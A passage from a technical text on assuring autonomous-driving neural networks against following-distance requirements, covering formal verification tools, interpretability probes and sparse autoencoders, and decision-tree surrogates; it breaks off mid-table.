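- 0.5v lies in [10, 15], so g − 0.5v lies in [5 − 15, 10 − 10] = [−10, 0]. ReLU turns all of these values into 0.
- v − g lies in [20 − 10, 30 − 5] = [10, 25]. ReLU leaves these values as they are.
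- a therefore lies in [−0.1 · 25, −0.1 · 10] = [−2.5, −1].

The acceleration is always negative, which proves the property. The result also proves that the network never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s². At these speeds, a gap of 10 m behind a car driving equally fast is far below the minimum, so SYS-2 soon requires braking at 4 m/s². A network can thus be correctly proven to satisfy "does not accelerate" and still break the actual requirement everywhere in the region. An assessor should therefore read the property before relying on the proof.

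Fortunately, properties are readable. Proof tools accept them in a language called VNN-LIB, in which this one looks as follows:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 5.0)  (<= X[0] 10.0)))   ; gap in m
(assert (and (>= X[1] 20.0) (<= X[1] 30.0)))   ; speed in m/s
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))                          ; acceleration
```

The last line requires a *positive* acceleration because the file describes a counterexample. If the tool shows that no input satisfies all three lines, it returns "unsat" and the property holds. If it finds such an input, it returns "sat" and the input. An engineer can give this file an identifier and link it to the requirement above it, and a reviewer can compare the two much as they would LLR-1 and HLR-1.

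### Where intervals are too coarse

Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that two quantities may come from the same inputs. Suppose training had produced this network instead:

a = 0.2 · ReLU(v − g) − 0.3 · ReLU(v − g)

The two terms add up to −0.1 · ReLU(v − g), so a still lies in [−2.5, −1]. But interval arithmetic treats the terms as independent. With the first in [2, 5] and the second in [3, 7.5], it gives a range of [−5.5, 2] for a. This range is correct but useless, because it includes an acceleration of 2 m/s², which never occurs.

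One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Both neurons are active throughout the region, so the tool can replace each with v − g, and the terms partly cancel. Another is to cut the region into smaller boxes. Splitting the gap into two ranges and the speed into five makes ten boxes, and interval arithmetic gives a negative acceleration in every one, and so throughout the region.

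The leading tools combine the two ideas. When the bounds don't determine whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, the tools also split the proof into a case for each. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so a proof for a large network may take too long even though the method always works in principle.

### Cruise control over five seconds

The interval example concerns one command at one moment, while SYS-1 concerns the gap over a whole drive. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, made an early attempt to prove such a requirement. Their network had five layers of 20 neurons and controlled a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. A radar supplied the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the network issued a new command every 0.1 seconds. The car had to keep this distance:

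safe distance (m) = 10 + 1.4 × own speed (m/s)

The car started at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind another car that began to brake at 5 m/s². The tool computed a set that contained every position and speed the two cars could reach in the next five seconds, and checked whether the gap could fall below the safe distance.

The tool proved that the car stayed safe when the vehicle ahead had an initial speed between 27 and 30 m/s, but found violations for initial speeds between 24 and 27 m/s. When Tran and colleagues added a small friction term to the model of the cars' motion, every case became unsafe. They call this surprising and conclude that a network trained on a simplified simulation may not work in a real system.

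That warning is sensible, but friction alone is a doubtful explanation. At 30 m/s the added term slows a car by about 0.045 m/s², so the car travels roughly half a metre less in five seconds, and the term slows both cars. Either the controller was already very close to the limit, or another difference between the two analyses mattered. For example, the simpler model moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the other moves continuously. An assessor who receives such a result should ask by what margin the car kept its safe distance, since "safe" can mean a margin of 5 m or 5 mm.

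The proof also couldn't support SYS-1 as it stands. At 30 m/s, the study's formula requires a distance of 52 m, while DEC-1 requires 103 m behind a car moving at the same speed. Under DEC-1, the simulated car is too close in every starting position.

### One command or the whole loop

Proofs about motion over time are harder than proofs about single outputs because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If the computed set of possible states is slightly too large after 0.1 seconds, the excess can grow over the 49 steps that follow. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that the best tools for this task still can't handle the network sizes and complicated motion of real autonomous systems. Tools for single outputs scale much better. Their method, CLIPPER, joins all the time steps into one large graph, with a copy of the network for each step,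 and bounds the graph as a whole. This preserves the connections between steps that a step-by-step calculation loses. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

For following distance there may be a way to avoid the harder problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have already proved, with pen and paper, that a car which responds properly to every short gap never hits the car in front. What remains is to show that the network does respond properly, and this concerns single commands. With the 9 m margin from PLAN-1, a strict version would be:

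for every gap below d_min + 9 m: the commanded acceleration is at most −4 m/s²

This is stricter than SYS-2, which tolerates some acceleration in the first second, but it needs no memory of how long the gap has been too short. The formula for d_min squares the two speeds. The VNN-LIB 2.0 language, defined precisely in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), allows products of variables, so an engineer can write the formula into the property. The argument also needs evidence that the brakes deliver what the network commands and that the perception network satisfies PER-1.

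Proofs about networks are easiest when the task has the least need for a network. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, would have developers write PLAN-1 as ordinary code.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an exception. Its inputs are few and clearly defined, but its developers still had a reason to use networks, which was to compress a very large table of precomputed decisions. They produced 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible pieces of advice, such as a left turn.

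Researchers have stated ten properties for these networks. Under Property 4, for instance, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when a slower aircraft is straight ahead and flying in the same direction. This resembles the following-distance problem, except that a handful of numbers describes the aircraft ahead.

When Tran and colleagues checked property 3 on all 45 networks, Reluplex, an early proof tool, took almost eight hours and NNV's exact method took 23 minutes. Both found that 42 networks have the property and three don't. Tran and colleagues write that "SAT" in the table of results means safe, but the 29 networks that a faster, approximate method proved safe appear under "UNSAT". An assessor who relied on that explanation would believe that 42 of the 45 networks were unsafe. The record behind a trace link should therefore say "property proved" or "counterexample found"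 rather than "SAT" or "UNSAT".

### The state of the tools in 2025 and 2026

Proof tools have improved a great deal since then, as an annual competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses formula-based bounds and splitting on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, against 12 other tools, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition. Two researchers created the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

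These are the best results on four of the 2026 problem sets:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

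Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit for each. A quarter of the answers were counterexamples, which show that the network violates the property being checked.

The table also suggests that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Tools settled almost all problems for networks of up to 68 million weights when only five inputs varied, but left a fifth of the photograph problems open. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the organisers of the photograph set had removed the easy photographs. Still, a camera image has far more inputs than the 3,072 in these photographs.

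A new problem set in 2026 concerned adaptive cruise control. The tools settled all 50 problems, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. The organisers have not yet published a description of the network or its properties, so nobody can link these results to a particular distance rule.

### Wrong proofs

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which had come second the year before, and one from α,β-CROWN. They list none for vibecheck. An early version of another tool, Agate, gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

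Some tools also return "unsat" without proving anything. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports success if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. On the generated images of a car ahead, SobolBox reported nine properties as proved, while the best tools proved eight. The organisers penalised two of SobolBox's answers. An assessor should accept a proof only if two independent tools reach the same result or if a small, simple program can check the proof step by step. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

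A subtler problem is that a property proved for exact numbers may fail by a tiny amount on the road because of rounding. Roy and colleagues explain that many tools treat a network's numbers as exact, although the car's computer rounds them after each operation. In 2026 the organisers no longer accepted a counterexample that only worked within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than they need. The interval example has ample margin, since its acceleration never rises above −1 m/s² and the property only requires it to stay at or below 0.

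### "A car ahead" in pixels

So far, every precondition has been a range of a few numbers. For a network with a camera, the precondition would have to describe all images that show a car ahead. An image in Mozumder and colleagues' dataset has 900 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 691,200 numbers. They point out that "in the same lane" depends on the curve of the lane, the wear of the paint, the light and much else, and that no existing language can express this in pixels.

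Ranges of pixel values can't separate images with a car from images without one, even in a simple case. Take two images of the same grey road, one with a black car ahead and one with a white car in the same place. A set of ranges that includes both images must allow each of the car's pixels to be anything from black to white. That includes grey, so the set also contains the empty road. The network could then be proved to brake for every image in the set only if it also braked on the empty road. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names the limits on what properties can express, along with scale, as the current challenge in verifying networks.

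The most common workaround is to start from one real image and let each pixel change slightly. The tool then proves that no such change alters the output. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained in a way that makes proofs easier. It classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly. For 66.0%, a tool proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255.

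These are real proofs, but they cover few other images of a car ahead. If the car moves a metre further away, many pixels change by much more than two steps. Another problem set in the competition lets the camera move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In the problem set with a car ahead, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The proof tool treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that if the requested distance is in a given small range, the estimated distance is in a slightly larger one. This property is very close to PER-1 and doesn't require defining a car in pixels.

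But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and it assumes that the generator places the car at the requested distance. This assumption can fail badly. In the green-light tests, Mozumder and colleagues' generator drew vehicles within 10 m when the text ruled them out. If a generator draws a car at 60 m when the requested distance is 50 m, a proof that the network outputs "about 50 m" certifies a dangerous error. For the same reason, either the generator or the network being checked could have caused the 12 counterexamples that the tools found.

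VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a property refer to values inside a network, so the precondition could use an internal signal for "car ahead" if engineers had found one.

Until then, a divided design gives the strongest combination of tests and proofs. Engineers prove PLAN-1 for ranges of gaps and speeds, and test PER-1 on images with measured distances. The estimated failure rate of the whole system then depends almost entirely on the tests. An end-to-end network can't be divided this way, so for E2E-1 engineers have only tests and proofs that each cover the images close to a single image.

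### Results that belong to one set of weights

A test or a proof checks the behaviour of all the weights together and does not show which of them fulfil the requirement. The first interval proof does show that one of the network's two neurons is inactive throughout the region, so the property would still hold if that neuron's factor were 30 instead of 0.3. Only the other neuron can be responsible for the braking. In a network with hundreds of active neurons, a tool that returns "unsat" does not identify which neurons could be responsible.

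Tests and proofs don't make it possible to search for orphans either, because both check only the situations described in a written precondition. If no requirement or test tag mentions motorcycles, a network that drives too close to them can pass every check.

The record behind the link must therefore identify the exact weights file, for example by a checksum, together with the property or test images, the tool and the software versions. Roy and colleagues note that engineers sometimes omit the version of the network's file format, although the meaning of the network's operations can depend on it.

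Retraining changes the weights, so none of the earlier results count as evidence for the new network. If the engineer removes 300 tailgating recordings to make the car brake harder, the new network may accelerate in a situation where the old one was proved not to. The engineer can reuse the properties and test images to repeat the proofs and tests. For the simpler model of the cruise control network, the proofs took 84 seconds in total. A manufacturer that relies on 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving would have to drive all those hours again.

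## Locating the requirement inside the network

A proof about the whole network doesn't show which neurons keep the car at a distance. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) proposed showing this with trace links between individual neurons and features, the conditions under which each neuron becomes active. Under existing standards, engineers link requirements to code instead. If one neuron responded to a vehicle ahead and another to a short gap, a reviewer could follow the decision to brake much as in `limit_accel`.

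Cheng and colleagues' own case study fell short of this. Their network received 84 numbers describing a motorway scene and suggested how to steer and accelerate. It was required not to suggest a quick move to the left when another vehicle was on that side. They checked this requirement by proof, but conceded that visualisation techniques gave them only part of the understanding they wanted. A year later Diehl, writing with Aravantinos, judged that nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron.

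### Directions instead of neurons

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, give the usual explanation for this difficulty. Networks often learn more features than a layer has neurons, so unrelated features share the same neurons. An invented layer with two neurons can hold three concepts:

| Concept in the scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | 0.87 |
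| Stop sign | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so switching it off to remove the concept "vehicle ahead" would also distort "red light". But each concept has its own direction, a distinct mixture of the two neurons, so later layers can tell the concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together. If all three occur in one scene, their values add up to zero, the same as on an empty road.

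A trace link can therefore end at a direction. The search for one that carries the gap to the vehicle ahead has five steps:

1. Choose a concept that the requirement depends on, such as "vehicle ahead", "same lane" or the gap in metres. The tags in the coverage matrix can supply the labels.
2. Run the network on labelled scenes and record h, the values of all neurons in one layer. Then fit a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from h. For the gap, a linear probe computes w · h + b.
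3. Test the probe on drives that played no part in the fitting.
4. Intervene on the layer. Adding Δ · w/|w|² to h changes the probe's reading by exactly Δ metres.
5. Let the rest of the network compute its output from the changed values, and compare the output with the requirement. Repeat this with random directions of the same length, and check that unrelated outputs such as steering stay the same.

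*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that people can understand an explanation of a vision model, test it in controlled experiments and use it to intervene precisely. Steps 4 and 5 address testing and intervention.

The requirement implies a precise result for step 5. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s with a real gap of 120 m. Shifting the internal gap to 110 m does not require braking, because the minimum gap under DEC-1 is 103 m. Shifting it to 80 m should make the car brake at 4 m/s² within a second. If the car only brakes a little harder with each metre removed, the engineer has found a signal that affects braking, but not the rule in SYS-1 and SYS-2.

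### Present but unused

An engineer who stops after step 3 knows only that the layer contains the gap. Suppose an invented network has two neurons in its last hidden layer. The first equals the gap in metres divided by 10. The second, h₂, is 1 when the brake lights of the car ahead are on and 0 otherwise. The output is

a = 0.5 − 4.5 · h₂

A probe recovers the gap to the car ahead perfectly from the first neuron, but the network's output doesn't depend on that neuron. The car brakes at 4 m/s² whenever the brake lights ahead are on, and accelerates even when it is 5 m behind a car whose brake lights are off. The network would pass many tests because short gaps and brake lights often occur together. Changing the first neuron's value reveals the fault, because the output stays the same.

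In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used the internal features of a single-camera planning network to recover whether the car was supposed to go straight, left or right, and succeeded in 98.3% of scenes. This figure is easy to overrate because the instruction is one of the network's inputs, so it is no surprise to find it in the internal features.

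*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by fitting a second probe to the raw input and comparing the two probes' results. The three networks it studies receive data about surrounding vehicles instead of images. A probe predicts which of 64 squares another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. The researchers then intervene by adding the direction for a different square to the network's internal values for that vehicle, and use another probe in a later layer to read the car's own plan.

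The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error in a simulator, and 40 of 64 for one that predicts the paths of several vehicles. This is good evidence that the networks often use these predictions, though the plan stayed the same in nearly four cases out of ten. The result also depends on the second probe, and the plan it decodes may not match the path the car would drive. The squares are also too coarse for PER-1. They are 12.5 m wide, and the grid ends 50 m from the car.

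The probes showed that the signal for the other vehicle became clear only in the last second before simulated crashes, which a collision rate can't reveal. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop.

### Rules about rear lights

A detector that outputs boxes around cars and pedestrians has no output for their parts, although safety rules may mention them. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, gives the example that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. Concept analysis adds the missing outputs without changing the detector. Engineers mark the eyes in some images and fit a probe that they apply at every position p of a layer:

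c(p) = σ(w · h(p) + b)

The function σ converts the result to numbers between 0 and 1, which form a rough map of where the layer's values indicate eyes.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, check such maps against rules. A rule for following distance could be "a rear light belongs to a vehicle". Let r be the value for "rear light" at one position and v the detector's confidence that a vehicle is there. Fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, has several formulas for "if r, then v":

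| Scene (invented values) | r | v | Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − r + v) | Gödel: 1 if r ≤ v, otherwise v | Product: min(1, v/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle missed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Vehicle detected | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty road | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the detector missed a vehicle although one of its layers responded to the rear light. The low truth value lets a monitor raise an alarm without being given the correct answer. On the empty road, the Gödel formula would cause a false alarm, and the product formula might. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that both formulas are unstable when r and v are small, and they list versions without this fault.

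They report that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of a detector's errors. Such a monitor only requires that the rear light be present in the layer, whether or not the detector uses it. But if the layer contains no trace of the light, r is close to 0 and the rule counts as fulfilled.

Schwalbe also checks that properties which shouldn't matter, such as a person's height, don't affect how a network represents a concept. For PER-1, engineers could fit a "vehicle" probe at 30 m and apply it at 150 m, where the same vehicle is a fifth as wide in the image.

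### Splitting the network into modules

Developers can divide the network into parts with fixed roles so that they don't have to search for where each requirement belongs. In a 2020 paper included in Schwalbe's thesis, Schwalbe and Martin Schels propose modularisation as a method for the ISO 26262 safety argument. In the car-following example, this means splitting the network f into a perception part f₁ and a planning part f₂, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). PER-1 then links to f₁ and PLAN-1 to f₂.

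These links hold only if f₁ passes nothing but the gap and the speeds to f₂, as in a strict concept bottleneck model. If f₁ also outputs 200 unlabelled values, f₂ may get the gap from those instead. Engineers can test for this by overwriting the labelled gap and checking whether the acceleration changes accordingly. They can also change the image while keeping all labelled values fixed, which should leave the acceleration unchanged.

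In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a side route in Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model. Such models are language models extended to take in camera images and produce movements. Alpamayo 1's language part processes the scene, and its trajectory expert plans the car's path. The researchers edited single objects out of images of 210 street scenes. They then compared the resulting paths and the values at the token (position in the sequence) where the language part hands over to the trajectory expert.

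About 17% of the removals left a smaller trace at the handover than the median but had a larger effect on the path's accuracy than the median. Panda and colleagues conclude that influence bypasses the handover token. This is plausible, but their other results allow different explanations. The expert magnified differences by a factor of more than 100 on average, so a tiny trace might be enough to produce a large effect. The paths also vary at random. Only 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three across three random seeds. Copying the handover values from the original run into the edited run would help settle this, because any remaining change in the path would have to come by another route.

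One of their measurements looks faulty. They report that removing an object from the image changes the values in the image-processing part of the network by about −10⁻⁷, and they treat the minus sign as meaningful. But they measure change as one minus a cosine, which can't be negative, so the figure is probably rounding error. That would mean two different images produced practically identical values, which suggests a mistake in the comparison.

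### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers find with probes only the concepts they thought of looking for. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that probes alone provide no reusable set of features for comparing models. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without any labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the values x of a layer from a few building blocks:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x)), x̂ = W_dec · z

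TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction in the current scene. Training makes the rebuilt values x̂ as close to x as possible. Engineers then name each feature after the scenes in which it is strongest.

Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, on a layer of GTRS, a network that scores candidate paths for the car. It captured 99.5% of the variation in the layer, but replacing the layer's original values with the rebuilt ones still lowered the score on a driving benchmark from 0.524 to 0.497. Several features responded to a car ahead, but they differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. "Vehicle ahead" therefore links to a group of features, some of which depend on properties that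 SYS-1 doesn't mention.

The scenes that activate a feature are also a poor guide to its effect. Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign, and recorded which features changed. Then they strengthened those features directly. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, which accounts for 3% of the variation. They tested the planner only on recorded scenes, so the effects over a whole drive are unknown.

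*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks of four, since one visual concept may need several. The team tested blocks and single features on three driving models, using concepts very close to those in SYS-1, including "car", "ahead" and "shared lane". They used F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, to score how well the best single block marked an object's place in the image. On their larger dataset, their method averaged 0.35 over cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Roads alone reached 0.67, so the other three averaged about 0.24. A block that marks vehicles this badly can't serve as a trace target by itself.

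Their interventions look more impressive. They selected 16 simulated crashes and searched for edits to the blocks that would prevent the crashes. In 11 cases, the edited model avoided at-fault contact in all three runs, and in six of those it also passed every other driving check. In one case, adding a direction within a block that responds to the rears of cars made the car approach a truck more slowly. Adding three random directions in the same block didn't prevent the crash.

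But that edit was ten times as large as all the layer's original values combined, so it probably put the model in a state that no road scene produces. It also worked when the researchers applied it away from the truck in the image. They have found a direction that makes the car slow down, but they haven't shown that the model normally uses it to keep its distance.

### From features to circuits

With circuit analysis, engineers trace which features feed which outputs. GTRS suits this well because it has a separate output, called a head, for each aspect of driving, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate the influence of each feature zᵢ on a head f:

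influence ≈ (∂f/∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ − average of zᵢ)

Like the influence function for training examples, this estimate assumes a constant rate of change. They then set zᵢ to its average for the most promising features, run the head again and measure the actual change. Finally, they discard connections that are weak compared with the strongest one.

The "car ahead" features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the data, in which a car close ahead often means a junction or a light. An assessor can treat this connection as an orphan, since no requirement makes obeying a red light depend on the car in front. Jeon and colleagues found a similar dependence from outside the network. When they removed all other vehicles from the scene, their networks left the road more often, although driving should have become easier.

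Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features, and the driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The rate of driving without at-fault collisions rose from 91.8% to 97.2%, while the progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. They had picked the features for their influence on the heads, so the features have no named concept that a requirement could be linked to. The autoencoder itself also affects the driving score, which rose from 0.524 to 0.552 with a larger autoencoder and no features switched off.

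Such a circuit consists of signals and doesn't identify the weights that process them. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

and looks for a sum in which each scene needs only a few of them. The vector vᵢ determines which signal a part responds to, and uᵢ what it passes on. If engineers could delete all parts except two and the car still braked correctly at every short gap, those two would be the closest thing in a network to a function marked `[LLR-2]`.

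### Backup paths and borderline gaps

Removing one feature at a time can miss the features that matter. Suppose two features both indicate a short gap, and the network computes

a = −4 · min(1, z₁ + z₂)

When both features are 1, the car brakes at 4 m/s². Setting only one to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough to cause the same braking. The braking stops only when both are removed. The rate of change is also zero for both, so the quick estimate misses them too. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that their "car ahead" features are partly redundant in this way. Testing every combination of ten such features would take 1,023 runs per scene, but testing only the whole group and all pairs would take 46.

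A circuit also covers only the scenes and paths that engineers used to find it. Motzkus and Bernhard computed theirs from the ten scenes that activated each feature most. When they switched to paths that would hit the car ahead, the same features influenced the collision heads much more strongly. For SYS-1, the decisive scenes have a gap just above or below 103 m, and they are unlikely to be among the ten that activate "car ahead" most.

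Even the best autoencoder that Tao and colleagues trained captured only 75% of the variation in the layers on average. The missing quarter could contain whatever makes the car follow motorcycles too closely.

### After retraining

Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Retraining can therefore put a concept in a different place, so a link to "neuron 177" is meaningless in the next version. The new network may also solve the task differently. Cheng and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on the same data. Among the networks for which the proof tool found a maximum, the highest leftward speed a network could output with a vehicle on the left ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s.

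How well a single feature matches a quantity also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how closely the best single features matched the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction. The average correlation was 0.85 with 256 features, but at most 0.80 with 1,024, because the larger autoencoders spread the same information over more features.

The trace record should include the labelled scenes, the layer, the settings of the probe or autoencoder, the interventions and the outputs that the requirement predicts, as well as the result of the search. Engineers can then repeat the search after every training run, as they do with their distance tests.

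### Whether the search is worth it

A sceptical assessor could object that none of this shows that the car keeps its distance. The manufacturer needs the tests anyway, and a direction that works in six cases out of ten adds little to them. Developers who want to know the network's estimate of the gap can design the network to output it. This objection seems right for a car that is still being designed.

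The search does find things that tests against written requirements miss, such as the connection from "car ahead" to traffic lights. In iPad, another planning network, Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera changed none of the features. If a manufacturer had linked a requirement about overtaking traffic to that camera, it would have linked the requirement to an input that the network doesn't use.

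For an existing end-to-end network, a gap probe that has passed all five steps may also be the only way to tell a wrong estimate from a wrong decision after a failed distance test. If the car follows at 80 m where DEC-1 requires 103 m, a probe reading of 105 m would suggest a wrong estimate, and the engineer would check the images and distance labels, while a reading of 80 m would suggest a wrong decision, and the engineer would check the recordings of tailgaters. The probe must be accurate to a few metres at that distance, which is far finer than the 12.5 m squares Jeon and colleagues used.

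## Using an interpretable surrogate model

A gap probe makes one number inside a network readable, while a surrogate model built to imitate the network lets a reviewer read a whole decision rule and compare it with the requirement. Whether that rule reflects how the car drives depends on how engineers use the surrogate.

| Arrangement | What drives the car | What a link from the requirement reaches |
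|---|---|---|
| Explanation: engineers fit a readable model to the finished network | The network | A model that stays at the company and matches the car only where the two agree |
| Replacement: the readable model goes into the product | The readable model | The rule that drives the car |
| Concept bottleneck: the network computes named concepts, and then the command from those concepts | The network | Part of what drives the car, if the concepts mean what their names suggest and nothing bypasses them |

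### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for extracting such a tree from a trained policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation):

1. Let the network drive, and record each situation with the action the network chose.
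2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree drive. Record the situations it gets into, but label each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 3 comes from an older method called DAgger. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car gets closer to the one ahead than it ever did under the network's control, so recordings of the network alone contain no example of what to do at that distance.

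VIPER also gives each situation s a weight when it samples the training data for the next tree:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the car takes action a now and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows the network from the start. The weight is close to zero on an empty road, where no action does much harm, and large ten metres behind a braking lorry. Weighting makes the tree much smaller. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions together), while DAgger needed 7,967.

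The trees for other tasks ranged from three nodes, for balancing a pole on a cart, to 9,757, for a simulated running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can look up the path through a deep tree but can't work through the tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

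The Pong network received images, but its tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. A tree for a camera-driven car likewise needs the gap in metres from another source, such as a simulator.

### A tree for following distance

Suppose engineers extract a tree from a planning network that can accelerate, hold its speed or brake at 4 m/s². A good result would look like this:

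```
estimated gap < d_min + 9 m ?
├─ yes: gap too short for 1 s or longer ?
│       ├─ yes: brake at 4 m/s²        [PLAN-1]
│       └─ no:  hold speed             [PLAN-1]
└─ no:  speed below the set speed ?
        ├─ yes: accelerate
        └─ no:  hold speed
```

PLAN-1 links to the upper branch, and a reviewer can compare the two as easily as they can compare LLR-2 with `limit_accel`. Orphans also become visible again. If the lower branch contained an extra question about motorcycles, somebody would have to find a requirement for it.

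The tree is this small only because the engineers supplied d_min as a precomputed input. Ordinary trees compare one input at a time with a fixed number, so a tree given only the gap and the speeds must approximate the formula in DEC-1 in steps. When both cars travel at the same speed, the minimum gap grows from 38 m at 15 m/s to 103 m at 30 m/s. Steps of 5 m would require 13 speed bands, each with further splits for slower or faster cars ahead.

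In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured how much such quantities help. They derived trees from networks that steer a team of five simulated drones. Trees that used the drones' raw observations chose the same action as the networks in 78.2% of cases. Adding quantities such as the distance to the nearest neighbour raised agreement to 97.9%. Each tree still had about 1,800 questions, so they suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths that lead to likely collisions and auditing those. For SYS-1, those would be the paths for short gaps.

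### What 99% agreement allows

The share of situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action is the tree's fidelity. It limits how often the network can break a requirement that the tree fulfils. Take any situation in which the network's action breaks the requirement. If the tree chooses the same action, the tree breaks the requirement too. If it chooses a different one, the situation counts as a disagreement. Every violation by the network therefore falls into at least one of these groups, so

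network's violation rate ≤ tree's violation rate + (1 − fidelity)

Suppose the tree never violates PLAN-1 and has a fidelity of 99%. At ten decisions a second, the car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and the network may violate PLAN-1 in up to 360 of them. To lower this limit to one violation an hour, the engineers would need a fidelity of 99.997%.

Testers must measure both rates on the same situations, which should come from drives with the network in control. They must also count two actions as the same only if they are identical. If testers count accelerations within 0.2 m/s² of each other as agreement, a network that brakes at 3.9 m/s² agrees with a tree that brakes at 4.0 m/s², but only the tree fulfils SYS-2.

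The bound is much weaker for whole drives, because one different action can change the rest of the drive. Farooq and Iqbal multiply the disagreement rate by the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, their bound on the probability of a collision is above 4, which they acknowledge is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. So they also ran the networks through 10,000 simulated missions and found collisions in 0.2% of them, compared with the 0.3% calculated from the trees. This result is reassuring about the drones, but it comes from testing the networks and would be equally strong evidence without the trees.

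### Where the disagreements fall

Average fidelity can also hide a total failure. In this invented hour of driving, the network ignores every short gap:

| Situation | Decisions | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap long enough | 35,640 | 0 | 100% |
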